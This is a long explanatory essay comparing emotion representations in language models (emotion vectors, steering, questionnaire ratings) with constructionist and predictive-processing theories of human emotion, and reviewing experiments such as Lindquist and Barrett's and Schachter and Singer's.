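Several groups looked for the same kind of representations in other models in 2026. Hollowell's replication, the closest to the original, follows the Anthropic method wherever the paper describes it and applies it to a version of Gemma-2-27B that has only been pretrained. It found much the same map of emotions. Since this model had never been trained to act as an assistant, emotion concepts of this kind can arise from predicting text alone. Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated, because that axis appeared only with the full list of emotions and in late layers. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) used a different method, based on the distances between representations, and found both valence and arousal in three other models.

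van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, worked with two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and only nine stories per emotion. Valence again emerged as the main axis, but at different depths. In Apertus it was absent from the first half of the layers and then appeared abruptly. In Gemma it was strongest a little over a third of the way through and then largely faded, although the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed similar. A layer two-thirds of the way through, where Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their measurements, would thus be a poor choice for some models. The stories mattered too. Both models showed a much clearer arousal axis with stories that Gemma had written than with stories by Apertus.

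Neither replication included the tests with Tylenol, the marriage or negation. The most direct evidence on how context changes an emotion concept from layer to layer therefore comes from one company's tests of its own model, which outsiders cannot inspect. Some support comes from earlier work on other models by Tigges and colleagues, who found that representations of positive and negative sentiment also respond to context, including negation.

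Wang and colleagues repeated part of their study on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Telling the model which emotion to express worked well. Steering, which adds an emotion's direction to the model's activations, worked in more than 92 per cent of cases for happiness and surprise, but in fewer than 5 per cent for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. The researchers suspect that safety training made the model resist negative emotions. If so, a model can represent an emotion and still be hard to steer into expressing it.

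### Prompting as the inference of a hidden concept

An older, idealized account describes what a model would have to do to choose the right concept. In 2022, Xie and colleagues published *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, about the ability of language models to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They assumed that a hidden concept, such as a topic or a format, governs each document in the training data. To predict how a document continues, a model has to infer from the text so far which concept is behind it. Its prediction is then an average over the possible concepts c:

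P(next | prompt) = Σ_c P(next | c, prompt) P(c | prompt)

The first factor is the probability of the next token if a particular concept is the right one, and the second is the probability of that concept given the prompt.

In the example of the woman at the door, c is the emotion she is to voice. Suppose that nervousness and joy are the only candidates, and that her first word would be "finally" 1 per cent of the time if she is nervous and 20 per cent of the time if she is joyful. If the panel is behind the door, nervousness might have a probability of 0.9, so the probability of "finally" is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 3 per cent. If her sister is behind the door, the probabilities of the two emotions might be reversed, and the probability of "finally" rises to about 18 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how changing one word in the prompt can change what the woman is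 likely to say without changing what the model has learned about nervousness or joy.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a concept given the prompt, P(c | prompt), depends on how common the concept is and how well it explains the prompt. The same two factors determine which stored conceptualization becomes active in Barsalou's theory.

Xie and colleagues proved their result for artificial text from a simple statistical process, and later work has cast doubt on how far it generalizes. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained small models on many versions of a mathematical task. With enough variety in the training, the models solved new versions that an ideal Bayesian reasoner limited to the training versions would have missed. In 2024, Falck, Wang and Holmes tested large language models directly. A Bayesian predictor's predictions should not drift on average as it extends a data series with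 its own output, because that output contains no new information. The language models' predictions did drift, and the researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The formula also treats emotion concepts as mutually exclusive, with probabilities that add up to one, but several emotion vectors can be active at once, as they were when Sofroniew and colleagues tested messages about betrayal. Nor is the similarity between a vector and the model's activations a probability. The formula is best read as a description of what good prediction requires, and the vectors as evidence that the model does something similar in a different way.

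### Comparison with pattern completion in a person

Sofroniew and colleagues remark that the model's concepts recall the theory of constructed emotion, referring to where the concepts come from. Whether the model also uses them as a person does is a separate question. In *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether such computations can teach us anything about those in brains. We can still compare the model with a person one step at a time.

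Activating an emotion concept begins with stored experience. Of the forms of storage Barsalou considers, a language model's is closest to superimposing all occasions on one network, because every training text adjusts the same internal settings. But a person remembers interviews and reunions from having been there, while the model is trained on written accounts of them, mostly by people who could leave out whatever readers already knew.

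Language models match the theory best at the next step, where part of a familiar situation activates the concept that goes with it. An eviction notice or a dangerous dose in a prompt activates a fitting emotion vector even though the prompt never names the emotion, and changing the context changes which vectors are active. Goldenberg doubts that language models have emotions but counts context-sensitive interpretation of situations as one of the two core functions of emotion, and these experiments bear on that function.

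There is less evidence that concepts compete in the model, as stored conceptualizations do in Barsalou's theory. Training favours common patterns, and later layers correct the first reading of a word such as "hard" or "happy", but none of the experiments shows one emotion concept suppressing another.

In a person, the active concept then fills in missing details, such as the dry mouth that the woman expects before the interview begins. In the model, an active emotion vector raises the scores of words that go with the emotion, so the woman's speech may mention a dry mouth that the prompt left out. Both add details that usually occur with what they were given. But a person's expectation can make her mouth dry, while the model only makes the words more likely.

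Finally, a person stores each new occasion, whereas a language model's internal settings normally stay fixed during use. What the woman says at the door remains in the context for the rest of that conversation, but it doesn't change the model's concept of nervousness.

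## Whether each instance is built for its situation

A prompt can activate the right emotion concept but not the version that fits the situation. The woman outside the interview room and a man waiting for a biopsy result may both be nervous, but on the constructionist account their nervousness would differ, because each brain constructs the emotion to fit the situation. A language model might also construct a different nervousness for each scene, or it might apply one standard concept of nervousness to both and take the details that differ from the text.

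Constructionists expect such variation even within one person. According to *Applying the Theory of Constructed Emotion to Police Decision Making*, a person's instances of anger should differ considerably even though the person calls them all anger. Other theories also allow for variation. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes classical views as holding that each emotion has a single bodily pattern and attributing departures from it to factors such as self-control or poor measurement. Prototype views hold that instances vary around a typical pattern, which still identifies the emotion. Constructionists deny that any pattern does this. Variation alone therefore does not favour constructionism, because the size of the variation and whether the instances still share a common pattern also matter.

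### One questionnaire for people and models

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) asked people and eight language models the same questions, instead of comparing brain scans with model activations, which can't be matched number by number. The Pennsylvania State University study now also covers models from 2026.

The researchers assembled 270 everyday scenarios for 15 emotions, including guilt, boredom, hope and disgust. They started with examples from participants in a 1985 study by Smith and Ellsworth, had GPT-4o write more, and then checked and edited the results with help from eight annotators. In each prompt, they named the emotion and asked the reader to imagine having recently felt it in that situation. They then asked 17 questions from the 1985 study, to be answered on an 11-point scale, about how pleasant the situation was, how much effort it required, who was responsible for it,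 whether it was fair and so on. They also told the models to imagine being a person who can feel emotions, so the models were voicing someone in a situation, as in the scenes at the closed door.

The researchers recruited 72 people in the United States and kept the data of 41, after excluding those who failed attention checks or left too much unanswered. Each person rated 30 scenarios, or about two per emotion. On average, 3.7 people rated each scenario, and the researchers averaged their answers. Each model rated all 270 scenarios.

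Each scenario's 17 answers define a point in a 17-dimensional space, and the scenarios for one emotion form a cloud of points. The between-emotion distance is the average distance between two emotions' clouds across all 105 pairs of emotions. For the within-emotion distance, the researchers split each emotion's cloud into random halves, measured the distance between the halves, and averaged over 30 splits and all 15 emotions. This distance tends to be larger when an emotion's scenarios differ more from each other.

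Both use the 2-Wasserstein distance. For two clouds A and B with n points each, it is

W₂(A, B) = √( min (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|² )

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing the points of A with those of B. In words, one pairs the points so that the squared distances are as small as possible, takes their average and then the square root.

An invented example with one question and four scenarios per emotion shows how this works. People rate how far someone else controlled the situation, giving the fear scenarios 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the anger scenarios 5, 7, 9 and 11. Paired in order, the ratings differ by 3 each time, so the between-emotion distance is 3. The four fear ratings can be split into halves in three ways. The halves {2, 4} and {6, 8} are 4 apart, and the other two splits each give a distance of 2, so the average within-emotion distance is 2.67. It is the same for anger. The ratio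 of the between-emotion to the within-emotion distance is 3 / 2.67, or about 1.1.

Now suppose a model rates the fear scenarios 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the anger scenarios 8, 9, 10 and 11. The between-emotion distance is 5, the within-emotion distance is 1.33, and the ratio is 3.75. The model has adjusted its ratings to each scenario, but less than the people did, and its ratings for the two emotions no longer overlap.

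### What the ratings showed

All eight models differed from the human sample in this direction. The last column shows the results after the researchers added random error to the models' ratings to match the uncertainty in the human averages.

| Measure | People | Models | Models with added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-emotion distance | 4.65 | 5.31–5.44 | 5.17–5.31 |
| Within-emotion distance | 3.60 | 2.15–2.80 | 2.96–3.43 |
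| Ratio of the two | 1.29 | 1.90–2.53 | 1.51–1.80 |
| Success in guessing the emotion from the ratings (chance 0.07, perfect 1) | 0.26 | 0.63–0.80 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Average distance between two models, or two groups of people, on the same emotion | 4.14 | 2.37 | 3.76 |

The models adjusted their ratings to the situation, but less than people did. Their average within-emotion distances were 60 to 78 per cent of the human figure. A model that rated every guilt scenario identically would have a distance of zero for guilt.

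The first two rows also partly measure the same thing. Before calculating the distances, the researchers rescaled the answers so that each question had the same overall spread for the human sample and for every model. This stops a model from seeming uniform just because it avoids the ends of the scale. But it also fixes the total spread, so less spread within each emotion means more between emotions.

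Some of the spread in the human ratings came from differences between people. Different people rated different scenarios, and the reliability of the averaged ratings was only 0.44, where 1 would be perfect. Part of the disagreement was stable, since a participant's differences from the others on half of their scenarios correlated at 0.66 with their differences on the other half. Such differences are real, but they are not changes in one person's fear from one situation to the next.

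The researchers estimated that with an unlimited number of raters the human ratio would rise from 1.29 to 1.39, still well below the lowest ratio for a model. Adding error to the models' ratings had a larger effect. It removed more than half of the gap in the ratio, and the difference in within-emotion distance was no longer reliably significant for QwQ 32B. It seems safe to conclude that the models are more uniform than people, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

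When a simple classifier predicted the emotion from the human ratings, it misclassified half of the disgust scenarios as contempt and 47 per cent of the shame scenarios as guilt. With the models' ratings, these errors fell to 17 and 23 per cent. The three newest models had the highest ratios, so the results show no sign that more capable models are becoming more like people in this respect.

In another test, the researchers asked models and people which of the 17 judgements best distinguish one emotion from another, then compared their answers with the judgements that did so in the ratings. The average correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.55 for the models. For people it was 0.06, indistinguishable from zero. One would expect this if the models rated scenarios using a general description of each emotion, which they can also state, while people responded more to the particular case.

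The models also resembled each other more than groups of people did. Models from the same company were not detectably more alike than models from different companies. The researchers suspect that the resemblance comes from the text all the models train on.

### Changing the prompt and the training

Naming the emotion may have affected these results. Including "you felt guilt" in a prompt could call up typical guilt regardless of the scenario. The researchers therefore retested the models without naming the emotion. The ratios fell to between 1.47 and 2.01 but stayed above the human ratio, even though the people had seen the emotion word.

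Without the emotion word, the models often described a different emotion. Another language model read their descriptions and matched them to the intended emotion only 53 per cent of the time on average. It never did so for contempt, and it often chose frustration for scenarios written for other emotions. It is unclear whether the models did worse than people would have, because the researchers did not test people without the emotion word, and a scenario written for anger might reasonably leave someone frustrated. On the scenarios that a model interpreted as intended, its ratio was 1.51 to 1.85, compared with 1.24 to 1.33 for the human ratings of the same scenarios.

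If people learn their emotion concepts from their culture, nationality should make some difference. The researchers prompted the models to answer as someone from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark or Japan. The ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those given without a nationality. One line in a prompt is a poor substitute for growing up in a country, but the models certainly contain a good deal of information about these countries and did not use it here.

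Descriptions of personality had much more effect. Models told that they were careless or disagreeable, for example, tended to rate the same situations as requiring less attention and effort. These descriptions made the models more variable, which lowered the ratio and brought them closer to people on that measure. But in 81 per cent of the combinations of model and personality, the ratings themselves moved further from the human ones.

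To find out when the uniformity arises, the researchers tested six successive versions of Olmo 3 7B, a small model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After the main part of pretraining, the within-emotion distance was already below the human level, but the emotions were not yet far apart. The distance between emotions grew most during the next stage, which used a lot of text involving reasoning. Later training as an assistant changed little, so it did not cause the uniformity, at least in this model. The researchers suggest that written accounts of an emotion tend to describe its typical causes, which would give a model trained on them fewer unusual cases to learn from.

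The study probably understates how much human emotion varies. The sample was small and entirely American, and the researchers kept only scenarios that clearly evoked the intended emotion. The fear a person feels while flirting with an attractive stranger, an example Barrett and her co-authors use, might have been excluded. Constructionism differs most from the prototype view in such atypical cases.

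The ratings are also self-reports, and a model could give two scenarios the same ratings while its activations were quite different.

### The objection to a consistent vector

Goldenberg and a fellow psychologist, James Gross, make a similar criticism of the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude. They argue that patterns of activity in the human brain vary across people and across instances of the same emotion, because people assemble an emotion anew each time they judge a situation. They conclude that a consistent fear vector looks more like a learned meaning than a flexible emotional process.

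The trouble with this argument is that the vector is an average over many stories. One can write the activations for story i as

aᵢ = m + uₑ + rᵢ

As before, m is the overall average and uₑ is the difference for emotion e; rᵢ is what is particular to story i. By definition, the rᵢ for one emotion average to zero, however large they are. The method would have produced a single vector for nervousness even if the nervous stories had little in common.

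Comparing new activations with the vector does not recover the lost variation. Suppose emotions had four possible features, and four instances of nervousness each lacked a different one: (1, 1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1). No feature is common to all four instances, so they have the kind of family resemblance that Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues described. Their average is (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with every instance. Someone who saw only the average and the similarities might well conclude that the instances shared a core.

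Consistent vectors are therefore compatible with highly varied instances, so they are not evidence that Claude's nervousness is the same in every scene or that it differs between scenes. Adding a vector to the activations can change what a model writes, but this shows only that the average has an effect when researchers add it.

Variability also probably does not separate emotions from learned meanings. *More than labels*, one of the studies Goldenberg cites for the variability of emotion, examined how the brain represents emotion words and found that those representations are widely distributed. Barsalou argues that people adapt even the concept of a chair to the occasion. If he is right, learned meanings are flexible too, and finding flexible activations in a model would not show that the activations were more than meanings.

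In *How should neuroscience study emotions?*, Adolphs (2016) argued against Barrett that emotions are biological functional states, distinct from people's concepts of emotion and from their conscious feelings. On that view, a vector derived from stories is evidence of a concept, however much the individual activations vary. For a constructionist, the variation matters more because the concept helps produce the emotion.

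The questionnaire study supports Goldenberg better than the vectors do, because it measured responses to single scenarios and found less variation in models than in people.

### The same dispute about the brain

Neuroscientists have been having much the same argument about emotions in the brain. As Kragel and LaBar recount in *Decoding the Nature of Emotion in the Brain* (2016), the search for a single location for each emotion had largely failed, and researchers turned to patterns spread across many regions. They train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled scans which patterns go with which emotion, and then test it on new scans. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* argues that the brain probably has no anger module, but that anger may still have a distinctive pattern of activity spread across regions.

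The classifiers work to some extent. In *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, which Barrett co-authored, a model of results pooled from many studies identified which of five emotions a study had targeted. Its accuracy ranged from 43 to 86 per cent depending on the emotion, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Kragel and LaBar had already concluded in *Advancing emotion theory with multivariate pattern classification* (2014) that distinct emotional states can be reliably decoded from activity in the brain and body.

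Perhaps the most impressive result came from Kragel, Knodt and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain*. They applied classifiers developed on deliberately induced emotions to people resting in a scanner with nothing to react to. The emotions the classifiers detected predicted what the participants said they felt, and varied with their mood and personality. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly tested vectors derived from stories on other kinds of text.

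In 2017, Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett replied to the classifier studies that the pattern a classifier finds is a statistical summary. It separates one group of scans from another, but no single scan of a frightened person has to contain it. Constructionists use this argument to defend their theory against apparent signatures of emotion in the brain, and it also applies to averaged vectors. They can hardly, then, treat a consistent vector as proof that a language model's emotion concepts are rigid.

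More generally, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein's *Decoding the Brain* rejects the common assumption that being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. A classifier may rely on differences that the brain never uses.

Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, examined individual instances of emotion using scans of 16 people who had each listened to 180 scenarios written to induce happiness, sadness or fear. A classifier trained with the emotion labels was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. A second program grouped each person's scans by similarity, without any labels. It found only one group for eight people, two groups for six people and three groups for two people, and the groups mixed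 all three emotions.

To check that the program could find categories if they existed, the researchers tested it on artificial scans with clear categories. It did better than chance even when they added a lot of noise. They also compared the two methods on cardiovascular data from 46 people's daily lives and on ratings of film clips. Again, classifiers with labels beat chance, but groups formed without labels did not correspond to the emotions.

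These results fit the constructionist view but do not prove it. Azari and colleagues, who include Barrett, acknowledge that the emotion categories may be real and that grouping without labels could miss them, because that method's results depend entirely on what the researchers measured.

### Measuring single instances in a model

Language models are better suited to such a test than brains are, because researchers can read the activations exactly and run thousands of scenes. But the test has to show that the emotion itself contributes something different in each scene. The activations after a scene about a skidding car will differ from those after a scene about a dinner party whatever the emotion, because the model represents cars and dinners.

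The 2011 brain-imaging experiment crossed fear and anger with physical danger and social evaluation, and the same design would work here. Researchers would write many scenes of each of the four kinds without naming the emotion, record the activations at the token before the character speaks, and compute two differences:

d_danger = a(fear, danger) − a(anger, danger)

d_social = a(fear, social) − a(anger, social)

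Here a is the average activation for scenes of that kind. Each subtraction removes the activation due to the type of situation, provided that the fear and anger scenes are otherwise well matched. If the model adds the same fear and the same anger to every scene, the two differences should be nearly equal. If it adapts either emotion to the situation, they should diverge by more than either difference varies between random halves of the same scenes.

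Even these figures are averages over a type of scene, so researchers would also need to examine individual scenes. They could subtract the average for each type of situation and then group the remaining activations without labels, as Azari and colleagues did with brain scans. If the groups matched the emotions, that would suggest each emotion has a common pattern, as the classical and prototype views predict. Groups that each contained several emotions would fit constructionism better, though they might also reflect details of wording.

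To rule that out, researchers would have to show that the situation-specific part affects what the model writes. They could take the activations for the nervous woman at the interview, subtract those for a calm version of the same scene, and add the difference to a calm version of the scene at her estranged sister's door. They could then do the same with nervousness taken from other family scenes. If both made her equally nervous, and about the same things, the model would be using the same nervousness in every situation. If the nervousness from the interview made her worry about being assessed, and that from the family scenes made her worry about the old quarrel, the model would have built each for its situation.

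## How a concept categorizes bodily sensation

The woman at the closed door has a racing heart and perhaps a tight stomach, and nerves carry signals about both to her brain. A prompt does not obviously give a language model anything similar for an emotion concept to categorize.

In Barrett's 2017 account, the brain predicts what the body is about to feel like, and signals from the body then confirm or correct the prediction. Categorization therefore largely begins before the sensation arrives, rather than after the brain notices a racing heart and uses a concept to name it. Barrett was applying active inference, a general theory in which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and uses the actual input to correct its predictions.

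### From prediction to categorization

*Concepts dissolve artificial boundaries in the study of emotion and cognition* (Hoemann and Barrett, 2018) gives the example of someone who hears a sudden noise while walking home in the dark. The noise could have many causes. If past occasions of fear best match the noise, the darkness and the person's raised pulse, the brain adopts fear as its best guess about what is causing these sensations and what to do about them.

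This guess consists of many predictions made at once, without the person's awareness. At the interview, the woman's brain might predict the sound of the door opening, a fast heartbeat, a tight stomach and the effort of standing up straight. Hoemann and Barrett hold that these predictions are the concept. On their view, fear outside an interview room is what the brain expects to sense and do there, based on earlier fears.

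The brain then compares the predictions with the incoming signals, and the difference is the prediction error. When the error is small, the brain keeps the prediction, which has already given the sensations their meaning, so the brain doesn't need to label them further. Lindquist (2026), in *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain*, adds that the brain saves energy by updating a prediction only when the signals differ enough from it.

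Barrett and Simmons (2015) describe three ways the brain can reduce a larger prediction error. It can revise the prediction, so that the woman feels excited after all. It can act on the body until the signals match the prediction, for instance by speeding up her heart. It can also change how much attention a signal gets, for instance by largely ignoring her stomach.

The last of these depends on how reliable the brain takes the signal to be, which researchers call its precision. The usual way to write the correction for a single quantity is:

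new estimate = prediction + w × (signal − prediction)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the signal is more reliable relative to the prediction. If the brain predicts 110 heartbeats a minute and the signals suggest 90, a weight of 0.5 gives a new estimate of 100. A weight of 0.1 gives 108, so the woman's heart seems to her to beat almost as fast as her brain predicted.

In this theory, an emotion is the state the brain reaches after taking prediction errors into account. The errors are only signals within that process, so *Emotion Beyond Bias* rejects the claim, sometimes used to summarize the theory, that emotions are prediction errors.

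Barrett and Simmons base much of their version on the anatomy of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Sensory areas have a well-developed middle layer that amplifies incoming signals. Some areas that control the internal organs lack this layer but have many cells suited to sending signals elsewhere. Barrett and Simmons propose that these areas send predictions about the body, and that the sensory areas calculate the errors in those predictions.

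Barrett and Simmons extend active inference, an idea that Friston and colleagues developed for movement. On this idea, a command to move the arm is a prediction of how the moving arm will feel, and errors do little to correct it. Barrett and Simmons suggest that if predictions about the heart and gut are similarly hard to correct, much of what people feel in their bodies may be what their brains expected, within limits set by signals from the organs. Their paper was an opinion article, and they said that the existing evidence for active inference came from vision and hearing.

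### A worked example

A simplified formula shows what the bodily signals contribute. Let s be the situation, b the signals from the body and c an emotion concept:

P(c | s, b) ∝ P(b | c, s) P(c | s)

The last factor, the prior, is the probability of the concept given the situation alone. The factor before it, the likelihood, is the probability of these bodily signals if the concept is right for this situation. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the two factors for each concept and dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives probabilities that add up to 1.

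Suppose the interview makes fear the most probable concept for the woman, but she also wants the job, and the company has already cancelled on her twice. Her heart is racing and her stomach is tight. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Excitement | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Anger | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

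The bodily signals raise the probability of fear from 0.5 to 0.71 and roughly halve that of excitement. Different signals could have made excitement more probable than fear. Suppose her heart is racing but her stomach is relaxed and her hands are warm, and these signals have likelihoods of 0.1 for fear, 0.4 for excitement and 0.1 for anger. The probability of excitement then rises to 0.63 and that of fear falls to 0.26, although the door, the panel and her history with the company are unchanged.

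If the signals are unreliable, they do not strongly favour any concept. With likelihoods of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the posteriors are 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17, close to the priors. Without b, the probabilities stay at the priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Fear is still the best guess given the situation, but no bodily evidence can show that the guess is wrong.

A racing heart mentioned in a prompt belongs to s, not b, because the model has no heartbeat that could contradict it. This leaves open whether some other signal in a model could serve as b.

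The likelihoods also have to be specific to the person and the situation, or b would help little in identifying an emotion, even in a human being. An analysis of 202 laboratory studies, which Hoemann and Barrett cite, confirmed that bodily responses do not consistently distinguish one emotion from another. Fear and anger both raised the heart rate, for example, so a general rule that a racing heart means fear would be nearly useless for telling fear from anger. The woman's bodily sensations can help tell them apart only if her fear before interviews has usually felt different from her anger before interviews.

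The variability that constructionists cite as evidence against dedicated emotion circuits also makes bodily signals less informative, unless the brain has learned different expectations for each kind of situation.

### How the concept changes the body

The formula treats b as something the brain only observes, so it leaves out the concept's effect on the body. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, describe the reflexes that regulate the body as following the brain's predictions. On this account, predicting a faster heartbeat makes the heart speed up. In Lindquist's example, the brain raises blood pressure before a person stands up so that enough oxygen will still reach it. Barrett considers this regulation of the body's resources the purpose of the whole process.

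If the woman's brain sped up her heart and then treated the fast heartbeat as independent evidence of fear, it would become too confident. Applying the same likelihoods a second time would raise the probability of fear from 0.71 to 0.86, although nothing new had happened at the door. David Clark's well-known 1986 account of panic attacks describes a similar loop, in which a person takes a fast heartbeat as a sign of danger and becomes more afraid, which makes the heart beat even faster.

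Barrett and Simmons report a proposal by Friston and colleagues that the brain turns down sensations caused by the body's own movements, so that they produce less error. This may be a safeguard, but it is unclear how far the brain does the same for a heartbeat.

Culture may also influence how the concept affects the body. Lindquist cites studies that link anger with inflammation in Western samples but not in Japanese ones. She suggests that Western anger includes the prospect of a fight, which inflammation prepares the body for, while anger in Japan has more to do with repairing a relationship. The evidence is correlational, and the two populations differ in other ways that might affect inflammation.

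The formula also has simpler faults. It starts from a fixed list of concepts, whereas constructionists think the brain builds a concept for each occasion. It also yields probabilities, which do not account for how an emotion feels. Lindquist thinks that feelings of pleasantness and arousal may be by-products of prediction. A person would feel good when the brain's predictions fit the situation and bad when they fit poorly, and arousal would come partly from preparing to act. If she is right, core affect is less of a raw ingredient than Barrett's 2006 model suggested, because the process that interprets it also helps create it.

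### Fear knowledge and unpleasant feeling

Knowledge and feeling constantly work together in ordinary life, so an experiment has to vary them separately to show that an emotion needs both. Lindquist and Barrett attempted this with 108 Boston College students in *Constructing Emotion* (2008).

The researchers first brought an emotion concept to mind without trying to make anyone feel the emotion. Students saw a photograph of two men talking, one looking mildly afraid and the other mildly angry. A third of the students told a story about the frightened man, and a third told one about the angry man. The rest saw a version without the men's hands and forearms and described a conversation about the trees of New England. The procedure worked as intended. Stories about the frightened man contained an average of 5.4 words or phrases related to fear, compared with about 0.2 in the other stories.

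Next, half of each group listened to stirring music while imagining something that would make them feel unpleasant and highly aroused. The other half listened to neutral music and imagined something neutral. Students plotted their feelings on a grid as they listened, and the music continued until they had stayed in the required part of the grid for four or five minutes.

Finally, all the students read a list of 50 risky activities, such as regularly riding a bicycle without a helmet, and marked the ones they would be likely to do. Lindquist and Barrett measured fear by students' reluctance to take risks. They did not ask students whether they felt afraid, because someone who has just told a story about fear might choose that word only because of the story. They were looking for what they call world-focused fear, in which a person experiences the world as threatening without necessarily thinking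 "I am afraid".

The table gives the average number of activities that students in each group said they would do.

| Story | Unpleasant, aroused state | Neutral state |
|---|---|---|
| About the frightened man | 20.50 | 23.61 |
| About the angry man | 26.16 | 21.72 |
| About trees | 25.72 | 22.56 |

Students who had fear in mind and also felt bad were the most cautious. Neither the story about fear nor the bad feeling had this effect by itself. Lindquist and Barrett concluded that the students had used their knowledge of fear to turn a vague bad feeling into a sense that the world was dangerous.

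The statistical support was modest. The general test of whether the effect of the feeling depended on the story gave a p-value just under 0.058, slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A more focused test of the predicted pattern gave a p-value below 0.01. Each of the six groups had only about 18 students.

The pattern is also more complicated than their conclusion suggests. The cautious group accepted only two fewer activities than students who had told the story about trees and felt neutral. Much of the contrast came from the other students, whom the unpleasant state made bolder, by about three activities after the story about trees and more than four after the story about anger. The results are good evidence that the same kind of feeling can affect people differently depending on the concept they have in mind, but weaker evidence that the cautious students were afraid. Someone with fear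 in mind could have an unpleasant feeling and judge risks more carefully without being in the state that most people call fear.

Lindquist and Barrett considered whether the story about fear had led students to imagine something frightening during the music, which would have induced fear directly. At the end, students wrote down what they had imagined, and the type of story made no detectable difference. But the unpleasant scenes they imagined often contained fear and anger, so the students were probably not as free of specific emotion when they reached the questionnaire as the design required.

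The study also provides limited evidence about the body, because it relied on students' ratings of their own feelings and reported no measurements of heart rate or other bodily responses. It tested whether a concept can shape an affective state. The claim that this state reflects signals from the body comes from the theory.

### An earlier experiment with adrenaline

Schachter and Singer tried to manipulate bodily arousal directly in 1962. They thought that an emotion consists of physical arousal plus an explanation for it, so they expected arousal without an obvious cause to become whatever emotion the surroundings suggested.

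The experimenters told 184 male students that they were testing how a vitamin injection affects eyesight. Most of the injections contained adrenaline, which makes the heart pound and the hands shake, and the others contained salt water. Some of the men who received adrenaline knew what symptoms to expect, while others expected none or the wrong ones. Each man then waited with someone who posed as another participant but worked for the experimenters. This person either fooled about with paper planes and a hula hoop or grew angrier and angrier about an insulting questionnaire.

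Schachter and Singer predicted that men who could not explain their symptoms would catch the other person's mood most strongly. These men did catch it more than the men who knew what the injection would do, but their own reports of how they felt did not differ reliably from those of the men who had received salt water. The comparison with the salt water group matters most for the claim that arousal contributes to the emotion. Even the men who waited with the angry person reported, on average, feeling more happy than angry. Schachter and Singer suspected that some men had guessed that the injection caused their symptoms, and the results came closer to the prediction when they left those men out.

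Attempts to repeat the finding mostly failed. In 1979, Marshall and Zimbardo gave people adrenaline and put them with a cheerful companion, but the drug did not make them happier, and a larger dose made them feel worse. In the same year, Maslach used hypnosis to produce arousal that people could not explain, and they tended to find it unpleasant whatever mood the companion was in. Schachter and Singer objected that both studies had departed from their procedure. In 1983, Reisenzein reviewed two decades of research and found no convincing evidence that arousal is necessary for emotion. He did find support for the narrower claim that arousal left over from something else can intensify an emotion when people mistake its source.

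These failures count against the idea that bodily arousal is neutral and can be interpreted as any emotion. They are less of a problem for Barrett's theory, because core affect is pleasant or unpleasant as well as more or less aroused. A person whose hands are shaking for no known reason may therefore already feel bad. In the formula, the likelihood of those sensations is high given fear and low given joy. A companion with a hula hoop raises the prior for joy, but not enough to offset this difference.

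Lindquist and Barrett also distinguish their theory from Schachter and Singer's by its timing. In the 1962 theory, arousal comes first, and a search for its meaning begins only if the cause is unclear. In Lindquist and Barrett's theory, conceptualization never stops, and affect and concept continuously shape each other. This makes their theory more plausible but harder to test with an injection that causes arousal. If the brain is always interpreting the body, an experimenter cannot produce uninterpreted arousal and then watch a concept change it.

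### Emotion without the usual feedback

Another approach is to remove bodily feedback. If bodily signals are necessary for emotion, emotion should weaken when they do. If the signals only correct the brain's predictions, people should be able to have emotions without them, though those emotions might fit their circumstances less well.

People have emotions about things that are not happening. The night before the interview, the woman can lie in bed, picture the panel and feel nervous. This does not show that she could feel nervous without any change in her body, because imagining the interview may speed up her heart. Lindquist and Barrett used imagination to produce the unpleasant state in their experiment.

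People can also respond to bodily signals that they wrongly believe they are receiving. In 1966, Valins showed men pictures of women while playing sounds that he controlled but told the men were their own heartbeats. The men rated a woman as more attractive if the supposed heartbeat had changed while they looked at her picture. Their belief about their hearts thus affected how they felt, but the false sound may also have changed their real heartbeats, and finding someone attractive is different from feeling fear or joy.

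Spinal cord injuries provide a stronger test. William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the perception of changes in one's body, and that fear without a racing heart or trembling would not be fear. An injury high in the spinal cord cuts off feeling from most of the body, so on a simple reading of James, it should take away much of a person's emotion.

Hohmann, a psychologist who had a spinal injury himself, interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries for a study published in 1966. They said they felt less fear and anger than before their injuries, and the loss was greatest in men injured high in the neck. One man said he still shouted and swore when he saw an injustice, but his anger no longer had any heat. Most of the men reported that their sentimental feelings had grown stronger.

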